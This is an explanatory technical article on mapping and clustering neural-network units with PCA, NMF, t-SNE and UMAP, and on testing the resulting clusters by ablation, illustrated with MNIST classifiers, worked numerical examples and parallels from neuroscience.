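# Dimensionality reduction for identifying functional neuron groups in neural networks

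## Units, ablation and what a functional group is

Dimensionality reduction for identifying functional neuron groups is a method for studying the inside of a trained neural network. A researcher runs many inputs through the network and records how strongly each of its internal elements responds to each input. A dimensionality reduction algorithm, which replaces long lists of numbers with short ones, then condenses the recordings into a two-dimensional map. In one version of the map, each point represents an element of the network, and researchers often interpret a cluster of points as a group of elements that share a function. They can test this interpretation by disabling elements and checking what the network then gets wrong. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, combined recording, mapping and disabling on small image classifiers, drawing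 inspiration from neuroscience.

### One image passing through a small network

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits. The network is small enough to follow by hand. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so it enters the network as 784 brightness values, one per pixel.

All 784 numbers go to each of 20 units. A unit is an element that outputs a single number for an input; many authors call it a neuron. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight of its own and adds up the products. A fixed rule named ReLU then leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative sum into zero. For unit *j*, with pixel values *x* and weights *w*:

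*a*ⱼ = max(0, *w*ⱼ₁*x*₁ + *w*ⱼ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ⱼ,₇₈₄*x*₇₈₄)

The result *a*ⱼ is the unit's activation for this image. If the products add up to 3.2, the activation is 3.2; if they add up to −1.5, it is 0.

These 20 units form a layer because they take the same inputs and none feeds another. Their 20 activations are the inputs to a second layer of 10 units, which work the same way but have their own weights. Those 10 feed the output layer, which has one unit for each digit from 0 to 9. The output units follow a different rule, softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each of the ten sums and divides each result by the total. The ten outputs are then positive and add to 1, and the digit with the largest output is the network's answer.

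A network that sorts inputs into classes is a classifier. Before training, its weights are random, so its answers are more or less random too. Meyes and colleagues trained their network by passing 60,000 labelled images through it 100 times, while an algorithm adjusted its 15,980 weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels. After training, the weights stay fixed. The network's accuracy is the share of new test images that it labels correctly, which was 94.64% of 10,000.

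Training of this kind sets a known role only for the output units, because the labels determine which of them should be high for each image. The 30 units in the hidden layers, the two layers between the pixels and the output, have no labels, so a researcher has to find out afterwards what each one contributes to recognising a 7.

### Ablation

One way to find out is ablation, which means disabling a unit and seeing what changes. In the digit network, Meyes and colleagues set all the weights coming into a unit to zero. The unit's sum is then zero for every image, ReLU leaves it at zero, and the next layer receives nothing from that unit. This is equivalent to removing the unit because they trained the network without biases, which are constants that a unit adds to its sum. A unit with a bias of 0.5 would still send 0.5 for every image after losing its weights. Meyes and colleagues therefore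 also set the biases to zero in the larger networks of 2020.

Those larger networks also contain convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights, called a kernel, slides across the image and produces a number at each position. The neurons at all positions share the kernel's weights, so zeroing the weights of one neuron disables the rest. In these layers, Meyes and colleagues ablate a whole kernel, which for simplicity they also call a unit.

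Setting activations to zero is one of several common ways to ablate units. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of such interventions, also lists replacing activations with their mean over a set of inputs, adding random noise to them, and replacing them with the values from a different input. The choice can matter. For example, a unit that outputs about 5 for every image carries little information about any of them, but setting it to 0 may disrupt later layers that adapted to the 5 during training. Replacing the activation with its mean avoids this.

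Here, ablation means disabling part of a trained network to learn what that part was doing. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) traces ablation in technical systems to Allen Newell, who proposed removing components from complex systems to learn what each contributes. Most "ablation studies" in deep learning now serve to justify a design. Researchers leave out a module, usually before training, and show that performance suffers. Pruning is closer in technique to ablation as used here, since it also removes weights from a trained network, but it aims to make the network smaller and reduce the computation it needs.

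### Two meanings of a functional group

In their abstract, Meyes and colleagues use the term "functional neuron population" for units that "act jointly in response to specific stimuli" or "have similar impact on the network's performance after being ablated".

Both phrases can be read in more than one way. The paper later describes acting jointly as showing covariant behaviour, which is looser than behaving identically. For example, a unit that outputs 1, 2 and 3 for three images is perfectly correlated with a unit that outputs 10, 20 and 30, though their values are far apart. Similar impact could refer to the drop in overall accuracy or to which images are affected. Suppose removing one unit makes the network misclassify 50 images of a 1 that it had classified correctly, and removing another does the same for 50 images of a 7. Overall accuracy falls by the same amount in both cases, but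 the new errors are on different images.

Grouping units by how they respond can produce different groups from grouping them by the effect of removing them. For example, an invented network tells sevens from zeros using three hidden units, A, B and C, and one output unit that computes a weighted sum of their activations. The network answers "seven" if the sum exceeds 1 and "zero" otherwise.

| Unit | Activation on a seven | Activation on a zero | Weight into the output | Sevens still correct after removal | Zeros still correct after removal |
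|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3 | none | all |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | all | all |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | all | all |

On a seven, the sum is 3 × 2 = 6, all of it from A. A and B respond identically to every image, so grouping units by response puts them together and leaves C out. But the output unit takes no input from B. Disabling A reduces the sum on a seven to 0, so the network labels every seven a "zero", while disabling B or C changes no answers. Grouping units by the effect of disabling them therefore puts B with C, although the two never respond to the same image.

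A unit's response depends on its inputs, but the effect of removing it depends on what happens to its output. *Multi state neurons* (2025), a paper on models of biological neurons, includes both in its definition of functional similarity. It scores how far two neurons share incoming connections and how far they share outgoing ones, then multiplies the two scores. Only a pair that scores high on both can act as a single neuron. A and B have the same inputs but no common output, so their product is zero.

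Single-unit ablation fails in a different way if B has the same outgoing weight as A. The sum on a seven is then 12, and disabling either unit alone leaves 6, still well over the threshold. A, B and C all look equally useless when removed one at a time. Only removing A and B together shows that the network depends on that pair to recognize sevens.

Researchers still group neurons by response. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) studies artificial spiking networks, whose units emit brief pulses, and forms functional groups from neurons whose activity has statistically significant correlations. It compares these with control groups of the same size, drawn from neurons that lack such correlations. This definition of a functional group does not require that removing its neurons affect the network.

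### Where both meanings come from

Neuroscientists have long inferred the function of a piece of brain tissue either from what makes it active or from what goes wrong without it. As an example of recording activity, Meyes and colleagues cite *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959). David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel placed a fine tungsten electrode in the visual cortex of 24 anaesthetised cats and recorded impulses from single cells while shining spots and slits of light into the animals' eyes. For each cell (they, too, often write "unit") they mapped the receptive field, the area of the retina from which light could change the cell's firing. They recorded several hundred cells and studied 45 of them thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. One cell fired strongly when a slit of light 1 degree wide and 8 degrees long was vertical and centred on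 its receptive field, but did not respond when the slit was horizontal.

Hubel and Wiesel discovered the importance of orientation by accident. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalls that they showed a cell a black dot on a glass slide for hours to little effect, until the cell fired at the faint shadow of the slide's edge. He also recalls an early observation of a group. When the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle visited the laboratory, Hubel and Wiesel were recording from three cells that had the same preferred orientation, but none of the three men saw what that implied. Mountcastle had already published a similar idea about the part of the cortex that handles touch. In a 1957 passage quoted in *Circuits and Synapses*, he groups neurons by response, treating those in a narrow vertical column as one elementary unit of organisation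 because the same class of receptors activates all of them, from almost the same receptive field.

Removal is the older approach. Franz Gall proposed in the late eighteenth century that separate regions of the brain house separate faculties, and Pierre Flourens tested the idea by removing parts of animals' brains. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, animals lost coordination and balance without a cerebellum, and motor function and judgement without a cerebrum, and Flourens concluded that cognitive functions are spread over the whole cerebrum. Work on human patients supported localized functions instead. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) cite Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke, who connected specific impairments with local damage in the nineteenth century, and the later case of the patient H.M., who developed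 a severe memory deficit after surgeons removed tissue that included most of his hippocampus.

*Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* sets out Gall's objection to Flourens. A surgeon can't be sure that the damage stops at the edge of the cut, and even if it does, the loss of a function doesn't show that the missing part was solely responsible for it. In an artificial network, a researcher can zero one unit without damaging anything else, so only the second problem remains. Meyes and colleagues concede that ablating single units cannot show whether a unit is important by itself or merely lies on an important path through the network.

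Different systems in the brain can produce the same behaviour, a property called degeneracy, so a task may have no region that is both necessary and sufficient for it. Genon and colleagues explain that this forced neuroscientists to revise an earlier hope. They had hoped to locate a function by combining lesions, which would identify the regions a task needs, with recordings, which would identify the regions that suffice for it. The version of the invented network in which A and B both feed the output is degenerate in the same way.

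### Why groups, and in what order

Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, attribute the historical focus on single neurons partly to the limits of recording technology. This focus also suited cells whose preference can be put into words, like the one that fired at an upright slit. Such cells are relatively uncommon. Many others respond to a mixture of things and still carry a good deal of information about the task, especially when researchers analyse them together. In a digit classifier, for example, one unit might be active for 1 and 7, and another for 7 and 9. Neither unit alone identifies a 7, but the two together do. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) traces the change of view in neuroscience through Rafael Yuste's 2015 proposal that ensembles or circuits are the functional units of the brain, and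 Saxena and Cunningham's 2019 "neural population doctrine".

In an artificial network there is a practical difficulty on top of this. The redundant pair A and B shows that some functions come to light only when units go together, but a researcher can't try every combination. A single layer of 512 units, the size of the fully connected layers in the 2020 networks, contains 130,816 pairs, and the number of larger subsets is far beyond what any computer could test. Something has to propose the candidates, and this is where dimensionality reduction comes in. In outline the procedure runs as follows:

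1. **Matrix.** Run a set of test images through the trained network and store the activations in a table, the activation matrix, with one row per image and one column per unit.
2. **Map.** Reduce the table to two dimensions. Condensing each row to two coordinates gives an image-level map, in which every point is an image; condensing each column gives a unit-level map, in which every point is a unit. The coordinates are the embedding.
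3. **Clusters.** Look for units that lie close together, check that the cluster is more than a product of the mapping method, and colour the points by some property, such as the class to which a unit responds most strongly, to see what its members have in common.
4. **Removal.** Ablate units and record how the accuracy changes for each class.
5. **New map.** Run the same images through the damaged network, draw the map again and compare it with the old one.

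The meaning of "functional group" changes between the third step and the fourth. The unit-level map groups units by response, whereas ablation measures the effect of removing them, so a cluster on the map supports at most a guess about what happens when its units are removed. Meyes and colleagues did not test that guess directly in their 2020 experiments, because they never removed a whole cluster. They ablated units one at a time and coloured each point on the unit-level map by the effect, and for the new maps they disabled a random half of the units in a layer.

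## Building the activation matrix

In their 2020 experiments, Meyes and colleagues trained the same network design separately on three datasets of greyscale images, each with ten classes: MNIST, Kuzushiji-MNIST (characters from old Japanese cursive writing) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes, shoes and bags). All three datasets have the same image size and the same numbers of training and test images. After 100 passes through the training images, the networks correctly labelled 99.0% of the test images for MNIST, 95.3% for Kuzushiji-MNIST and 91.2% for Fashion-MNIST.

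An image passes through three convolutional layers, each with 64 kernels of 5 by 5 pixels that move one pixel at a time. A two-pixel border of zeros around the input keeps the output grid the same size as the input grid. Max-pooling follows each convolutional layer, dividing the grid into 2 by 2 blocks and keeping only the largest value in each. Next are two fully connected layers of 512 units, where every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. The output layer has one unit per class.

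Meyes and colleagues ran the test images through each trained network and stored the activations in a matrix with 9,984 rows and 17,280 columns, about 172.5 million numbers. Sixteen of the 10,000 test images are missing because the team processed images in batches of 32, and 9,984 is the largest multiple of 32 below 10,000.

### Where the 17,280 columns come from

The paper gives 17,280 as the number of neurons in each network without showing the sum. The architecture has exactly this many if you count the convolutional units after pooling and leave out the ten output units.

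| Layer | Grid after pooling | Units per kernel | Units in the layer | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 14 × 14 | 196 | 12,544 | 72.6% |
| Second convolutional | 7 × 7 | 49 | 3,136 | 18.1% |
| Third convolutional | 3 × 3 | 9 | 576 | 3.3% |
| Two fully connected | none | none | 1,024 | 5.9% |
| Total | | | 17,280 | |

This breakdown is an inference, but it is probably correct, since counting the convolutional units before pooling would give 66,880 columns. It implies that about 73% of the points on a unit-level map of the whole network come from the first layer, where each unit responds to only a small patch of the image. The two fully connected layers, which combine information from the whole image, contribute about 6%.

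The breakdown also affects how to read a map coloured by the effects of ablation. Meyes and colleagues ablated whole kernels, so they gave every neuron in a kernel the same value. They count 25 neurons per kernel, but 25 is the number of weights in a 5-by-5 grid. Each kernel has one column for every position left after pooling, which is 196 columns in the first layer. A patch of 196 points in the same colour could therefore come from a single measurement. The map's 17,280 points share the results of at most 1,216 separate ablations, one for each of the 192 kernels and 1,024 fully connected units.

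### Rows and columns

The Meyes matrix has 9,984 rows, one per image, and 17,280 columns, one per unit. Reducing the rows gives a map of the images, which start with 17,280 coordinates each, and reducing the columns gives a map of the units, which start with 9,984 each.

In an activation matrix with inputs as rows and neurons as columns, each column lists one neuron's outputs over a finite set of inputs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines this list as the neuron's representation and distinguishes it from the more familiar representation of one input by a whole layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, uses the same layout.

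An image-level map can use only some of the columns, such as the 512 from the first fully connected layer, to show how that layer represents the images. A unit-level map can include units from any layer, because all columns have the same length, with one entry per image. Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, gave this as a reason to describe units by their activations instead of their weights. In the Meyes network, for example, a unit in the first fully connected layer has 576 incoming weights and a unit in the second has 512, so their weights wouldn't form columns of equal length. Weights can also contain information unrelated to the data, such as the weight on a pixel that is black in every image.

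Some researchers fill the matrix with values other than activations, either each unit's variance on each of several tasks or a score for its contribution to the output.

### Distance between units

Before a reduction method can place similar units together, it needs a measure of how far apart two columns are. Suppose three units respond to four images as follows:

*a* = (10, 10, 0, 0)
*b* = (1, 1, 0, 0)
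*d* = (0, 0, 1, 1)

Units *a* and *b* respond to the same two images, *a* ten times as strongly, while *d* responds to the other two. Euclidean distance, the most common measure, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two units' activations on each image. It is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 between *b* and *d*, but √(81 + 81), or about 12.7, between *a* and *b*. A map based on these distances would put *b* closer to *d* than to *a*, even though *a* and *b* respond to the same images.

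The Pearson correlation *r* compares the patterns instead. For units *u* and *v* with mean activations *ū* and *v̄*, it is

*r* = Σ(*u*ₖ − *ū*)(*v*ₖ − *v̄*) / √[Σ(*u*ₖ − *ū*)² × Σ(*v*ₖ − *v̄*)²]

where each sum runs over all images *k*. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 1 − *r* serves as a distance.

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Correlation *r* | Correlation distance 1 − *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
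| *a* and *b* | 12.7 | 1 | 0 |
| *b* and *d* | 2.0 | −1 | 2 |
| *a* and *d* | 14.2 | −1 | 2 |

Correlation distance puts *a* and *b* in the same place and *d* as far away as possible. Cosine similarity, another common choice, measures the angle between two lists and also ignores their size. Klabunde and colleagues note that it equals the correlation when both lists have a mean of zero, but it can mislead when they don't. Two units with activations (6, 6, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 6, 6) respond most strongly to different images and have a correlation of −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 because both have a large constant part.

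The sign of the correlation matters too. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) uses the absolute value to find units that depend on each other statistically. On that measure *b* and *d* are perfectly similar, since the activation of one determines the other. The absolute value makes sense for finding units that carry the same information, but the sign has to be kept when looking for units that are active together.

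Meyes and colleagues report reducing their matrix using UMAP with its default parameters, which include Euclidean distance. They describe no rescaling of the matrix beforehand, and they mention large differences between the activations in different layers. Their unit-level maps therefore probably group units partly by how strongly they respond, and a cluster could contain units with little in common except small activations.

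### Normalisation

Rescaling the columns first makes Euclidean distance safe to use. Gigante and colleagues z-score each unit, which means subtracting its mean activation over all inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, *a* and *b* both become (1, 1, −1, −1) and *d* becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1). The Euclidean distance is now 0 between *a* and *b* and 4 between *b* and *d*. For any two z-scored units *i* and *j* with correlation *r* over *p* inputs,

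‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖² = 2*p*(1 − *r*)

because the squares in each list add up to *p* and the products of the two lists add up to *pr*. Z-scoring followed by Euclidean distance therefore ranks pairs of units in exactly the same order as correlation distance.

Gigante and colleagues give two reasons for z-scoring. They found that most of the variation in their data came from the biases, which don't depend on the input. The absolute size of a difference in activation also means little, because the next layer can magnify it with a larger weight.

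*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) describes the symmetry behind the second reason. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number *c* and dividing its outgoing weights by *c* leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, a unit with an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 6 to the next sum. If its incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight is reduced to 0.3, its activation becomes 20 and it still contributes 6. The unit would move a long way on a map of raw activations, even though the network computes the same thing.

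There are reasons to keep the scale, however. Many networks are trained with a penalty on their squared weights, and Kobialka and colleagues show that this penalty favours the version of a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are equally large, which makes the size of its activations less arbitrary. Lange and colleagues also cite an argument by Simon Kornblith and others that the directions of greatest variation in activations affect learning and correlate with differences that people perceive. But they didn't want a few highly variable units to dominate a measure of a whole layer.

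Lange and colleagues then tried both options on 249 small networks trained on MNIST. When they grouped units by how they respond, normalising made little difference to which units ended up together. But they clustered each layer's units separately, and each layer had only 64 units. Their result is therefore weak evidence for how normalising affects a matrix that combines five layers with very different activation sizes, where it should matter most.

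Scaling each layer as a whole is a weaker remedy because it removes differences in scale between layers but keeps those between units of the same layer. If *a*, *b* and *d* are in one layer, dividing all their activations by 10 gives a distance of 0.2 between *b* and *d* and 1.27 between *a* and *b*, so the wrong pair is still the closest. Meyes and colleagues rescaled activations to between 0 and 1 within each layer, but they describe this only for colouring the points.

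Normalising columns also changes an image-level map, though less. Subtracting a unit's mean from its column shifts all images by the same amount, so the Euclidean distances between them stay the same. Dividing by the standard deviation changes those distances because it gives every unit equal influence on where an image is placed. This helps if a few strong units would otherwise dominate, but hurts if many weak units respond mostly to noise.

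### Positions and tokens

A convolutional kernel produces a grid of activations for each image, so a researcher has to decide how to fit the grid into the table. Raghu and colleagues describe two options. One gives every position its own column, which is evidently how Meyes and colleagues reached 17,280 columns. The other gives each kernel a single column and stacks the activations from all its positions there. In the first layer of the Meyes network, this would produce 64 columns of almost two million entries each (196 positions times 9,984 images), which are too long to fit in the same matrix as the columns for the fully connected units.

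Averaging a kernel's activations over all positions avoids this problem. Each kernel then has one number per image, and the Meyes matrix would shrink from 17,280 columns to 1,216, with the first layer supplying 5% of them instead of 73%. Each column would also correspond to something that Meyes and colleagues ablated. However, averaging discards location. A kernel that detects vertical strokes has the same average whether the stroke is on the left or the right, while separate columns for each position would distinguish the two.

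The same problem arises in language models, which divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words). A unit has an activation for each token, so each row of the matrix can represent a token or a whole text. If each row is a text and activations are averaged, a unit that outputs 8 for one token in a 16-token text and 0 for the others gets the same value, 0.5, as a unit that outputs 0.5 for every token. If the first unit detects a rare word, averaging makes that unit much harder to find.

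### Choosing the inputs

Raghu and colleagues describe a neuron by its outputs on a chosen set of inputs. A complete description would cover every possible input, but they consider this impractical and unnecessary because they care about how a neuron represents a particular kind of data, such as natural images. A group can therefore appear only if the chosen inputs separate its members from other neurons.

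Take one unit that outputs 1 for every 1 and 7 and otherwise 0, and another that does the same for every 7 and 9. Their correlation depends entirely on which digits the researcher includes, in equal numbers:

| Digits in the test set | Correlation between the two units |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 7 and 9 | 0 |
| 0 and 7 | 1 |
| 1 and 9 | −1 |

The units can appear unrelated, identical or opposite depending on which images are selected, even though the network is the same. The proportion of each digit also matters. If most of the images are of a 0 or a 7, the correlation moves towards 1.

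Real networks show similar effects. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examines single neurons in BERT, a language model, by collecting the sentences that activate them most. On one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 suggested a pattern related to song titles. On 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, its top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Many neurons showed a consistent pattern within each dataset, so a researcher with only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the pattern. The paper recommends testing on several datasets.

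*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports the same problem in a vision network. Each label's score is the area where the neuron's activity and the object overlap, as a share of the total area they cover. On images from the ADE20k dataset, the best label for one neuron was "pool table", which scored 0.135, while "airplane" scored 0. On images from the Pascal dataset, the best label for the same neuron was "airplane", which scored 0.079, while "pool table" scored 0.002. Even the best scores are low, so neither label described the neuron well. Both papers concern labels for single neurons, and neither tests whether clusters of neurons change with the dataset. The table of digits suggests that they would, since the distances between units come from the same activations.

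Whether the inputs come from the training data seems to matter less. Gigante and colleagues built their plots from MNIST images outside the training set, then repeated the experiment with training images and got plots that looked very similar. In both versions, networks that memorised more had less spread between units, with correlations of −0.98 and −0.95.

*FlowGenesis* (2026) includes a simple check on whether groups depend on the particular examples used. It splits the examples into two subsets and computes the correlations between neurons on the first. A clustering algorithm then forms at most five groups, using 1 − *r* as the distance. The correlations are computed again on the second subset to see whether neurons in the same group still respond alike. This guards against chance correlations, which are easy to find when there are many units and few examples. The 17,280 units of the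 Meyes network form about 149 million pairs. Even if all the units were unrelated, several hundred thousand pairs would have a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3 by chance in a sample of 100 images. However, the check can't reveal a bias that both subsets share. For example, if neither contains a 9, units that differ only in their response to 9s will look identical in both.

### Units that never fire

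Some ReLU units output zero for every image in the test set. Their standard deviation is zero, so z-scoring would divide zero by zero, and their correlation with any other unit is undefined. The same is true of a unit with any other constant output. The Meyes network for MNIST is likely to have such units. After pooling, a first-layer unit in the corner of the grid depends on only 16 pixels in the corner of the image, which are background in practically every picture of a digit.

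Raw Euclidean distance raises no error for silent units, but the map can mislead. All silent units are at distance zero from each other, so they form a tight cluster whose members share only their silence. Weak units also end up near this cluster. In the example with four images, a silent unit is 1.4 away from both *b* and *d*, closer than *b* and *d* are to each other.

Lange and colleagues avoid the division by zero by setting a small minimum for the denominator, which gives a silent unit a similarity of zero to every other unit. Meyes and colleagues similarly set a unit's selectivity score, which measures how strongly it prefers one class, to zero when the denominator is zero. A silent unit then gets the same score as one that responds equally strongly to all ten classes. It is clearer to remove constant columns before drawing the map and report how many there were. A removed unit may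 still have a function, since it might respond to inputs that the test set lacks.

Units that almost never fire are harder to deal with. Suppose a unit outputs 0.01 for one of the 9,984 images and zero for the rest. After z-scoring, its value for that image is about 100, the same as if the original activation had been 10. Two such units that fire for the same image have a correlation of 1 and end up at the same point. Requiring a unit to fire for some minimum number of images prevents this, but it also removes any unit that detects something rare.

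## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP turn the matrix into a map

A flat map can't reproduce all the distances between points that have thousands of coordinates each, so every reduction method preserves some distances and distorts others. Principal component analysis (PCA) mostly preserves large distances. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) mostly preserve which points are close neighbours. Meyes and colleagues drew their maps with UMAP. PCA is simpler, and researchers often run it first to reduce the number of coordinates before applying t-SNE or UMAP.

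### PCA

PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The first two directions become the axes of the map. They come from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix *M* into three factors:

*M* = *USV*ᵀ

If *M* has one row per image and one column per unit, each column of *U* contains one number per image and each column of *V* contains one number per unit. The columns of *U* all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and so are the columns of *V*. *S* is zero except on its diagonal, which lists the singular values *s*₁ ≥ *s*₂ ≥ … from largest to smallest. Multiplying the factors out gives the activation of unit *j* for image *i*:

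*M*ᵢⱼ = *s*₁*u*ᵢ₁*v*ⱼ₁ + *s*₂*u*ᵢ₂*v*ⱼ₂ + …

The first two terms approximate *M* with a smaller squared error than any other sum of two such products. The same decomposition gives a map of the images, with coordinates in the first two columns of *US*, and a map of the units, with coordinates in the first two columns of *VS*.

The three units used earlier to compare distances, *a* = (10, 10, 0, 0), *b* = (1, 1, 0, 0) and *d* = (0, 0, 1, 1), form a matrix with four rows and three columns. Its singular values are about 14.2, 1.4 and 0, so two dimensions are enough to reproduce it exactly.

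| Point | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Images 1 and 2 | 10.05 | 0 |
| Images 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit *a* | 14.14 | 0 |
| Unit *b* | 1.41 | 0 |
| Unit *d* | 0 | 1.41 |

The distances between units are the same as before, but the map also shows what *a* and *b* have in common. Both units lie in the same direction from the origin as images 1 and 2, the images that activate them.

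PCA measures variation around a mean, so the mean must be subtracted first, a step this example omits. Which mean to subtract depends on the map. A map of images uses each unit's mean over all images (the column means), while a map of units uses each image's mean over all units (the row means). These subtractions produce different matrices, so a single decomposition is a true PCA for only one of the two maps. In the example, subtracting the column means reduces the distance between *a* and *b* from 12.7 to 9.

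The unit coordinates from a column-centred matrix are useful because they reflect how the units vary together. If the columns are z-scored, the angle between two units in the full set of components gives their correlation. It helps to state which means were subtracted, because the same matrix can produce two different "PCA maps" of the units depending on that choice.

Neuroscientists use PCA in the same way on brain recordings. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an eigendecomposition of the covariance matrix, which gives the same directions as decomposing the centred matrix. Each component is a weighted sum of neurons, and its eigenvalue is the variance it captures. The paper warns that neurons with high firing rates tend to vary more and can therefore dominate the components. In the example,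 *a* accounts for 98% of the variance after column-centring, so without z-scoring the first component is almost entirely *a*.

Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues also applied several methods to recordings from the hippocampus, motor cortex and prefrontal cortex. Linear methods such as PCA often gave results similar to non-linear ones. Where behaviour was more complex, the non-linear methods tended to need fewer dimensions, but their results could be harder to interpret.

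### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) returns groups directly, rather than a map on which someone has to find them. It approximates *M* by a product *WH* of two matrices with no negative entries. Each row of *H* lists how strongly every unit belongs to one group, and the matching column of *W* lists how active that group is for every image. With two groups, the example factors exactly. The rows of *H* are (10, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which put *a* and *b* in one group and *d* in the other. A unit can also belong to several groups. Groups can only add to each other because nothing is negative, whereas PCA components usually mix positive and negative weights that partly cancel. NMF suits ReLU activations, which are never negative, but not z-scored activations, which can be. The main drawbacks are that the researcher has to guess the number of groups and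 that different starting values can lead to different groups. Even so, *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018), the paper that introduced that method, recommends PCA or NMF over UMAP when interpretability is critical.

### t-SNE

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), van der Maaten and Hinton start by converting distances into probabilities. Imagine choosing a neighbour for point *i* at random, with better odds for nearer points. If *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between *i* and *j* in the original data, the probability of choosing *j* is

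*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points *k* other than *i*. The width σᵢ controls how quickly the odds fall with distance. For three candidates at distances 1, 2 and 3, a width of 1 gives probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. A width of 10 makes all three close to one third.

Users don't set the widths themselves. They set the perplexity, defined as 2 to the power of *H*, where *H* = −Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*) is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. Perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. It is 1.7 for the probabilities 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and 3 when all three are equal. The algorithm then searches for the width at each point that gives the chosen perplexity, so points in dense regions get small widths and points in sparse regions get large ones. Averaging the two directions gives a single value for each pair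 among *n* points:

*p*ᵢⱼ = [*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)] / 2*n*

This also ensures that an outlier affects the map. Its own probabilities add up to 1 however far away its neighbours are.

On the map, where the points have positions *y*, a different formula converts distances into probabilities:

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖*y*ₖ − *y*ₗ‖²)⁻¹

The top line is the kernel, a curve that turns a distance into a similarity. This one is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which explains the "t" in the name. Its tails are heavy, meaning that it falls slowly at long distances. An earlier version of the method used a Gaussian, exp(−‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²), on the map as well. The two kernels, before division by the sum, require very different distances for the same similarity:

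| Similarity | Distance on the map, Gaussian | Distance on the map, t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 9.95 |

The heavy tail solves what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. A flat map has too little room for all the points at a moderate distance from a given point. For example, eleven points can all be equally far from each other in ten dimensions, but only three can on a flat map. With a Gaussian kernel, many weak attractions pull points together in the middle of the map and close the gaps between clusters. The t-SNE kernel hardly changes the distances between close neighbours but lets moderately dissimilar points move much further apart.

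The positions come from minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the *q* values are from the *p* values:

*C* = Σᵢ≠ⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ)

This measure penalises separating neighbours more than placing distant points close together. Using natural logarithms, a pair with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.01, which are neighbours in the data but far apart on the map, adds 0.23 to the total. If the values are swapped, so that distant points end up close together, the pair's own term is −0.02. This mistake still raises the total indirectly, because all *q* values add up to 1 and a *q* that is too large leaves less for the other pairs. But the effect is small, so t-SNE is much better at keeping neighbours together than at placing distant clusters correctly.

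The algorithm starts from random positions close to the origin and moves the points in small steps. Two points attract each other if *p*ᵢⱼ is larger than *q*ᵢⱼ and repel each other if it is smaller. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied all *p* values by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, a technique they call early exaggeration. This produces tight clusters with empty space between them, which makes it easier for the clusters to move past each other into a good arrangement.

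Van der Maaten and Hinton, who introduced t-SNE, first used PCA to reduce each dataset to 30 dimensions, which speeds up the calculation and removes some noise. Standard t-SNE still compares every pair of points, and they considered it impractical for datasets much larger than 10,000 points. The 17,280 units of the Meyes network would have been too many for this version, but later versions use approximations that handle far larger datasets.

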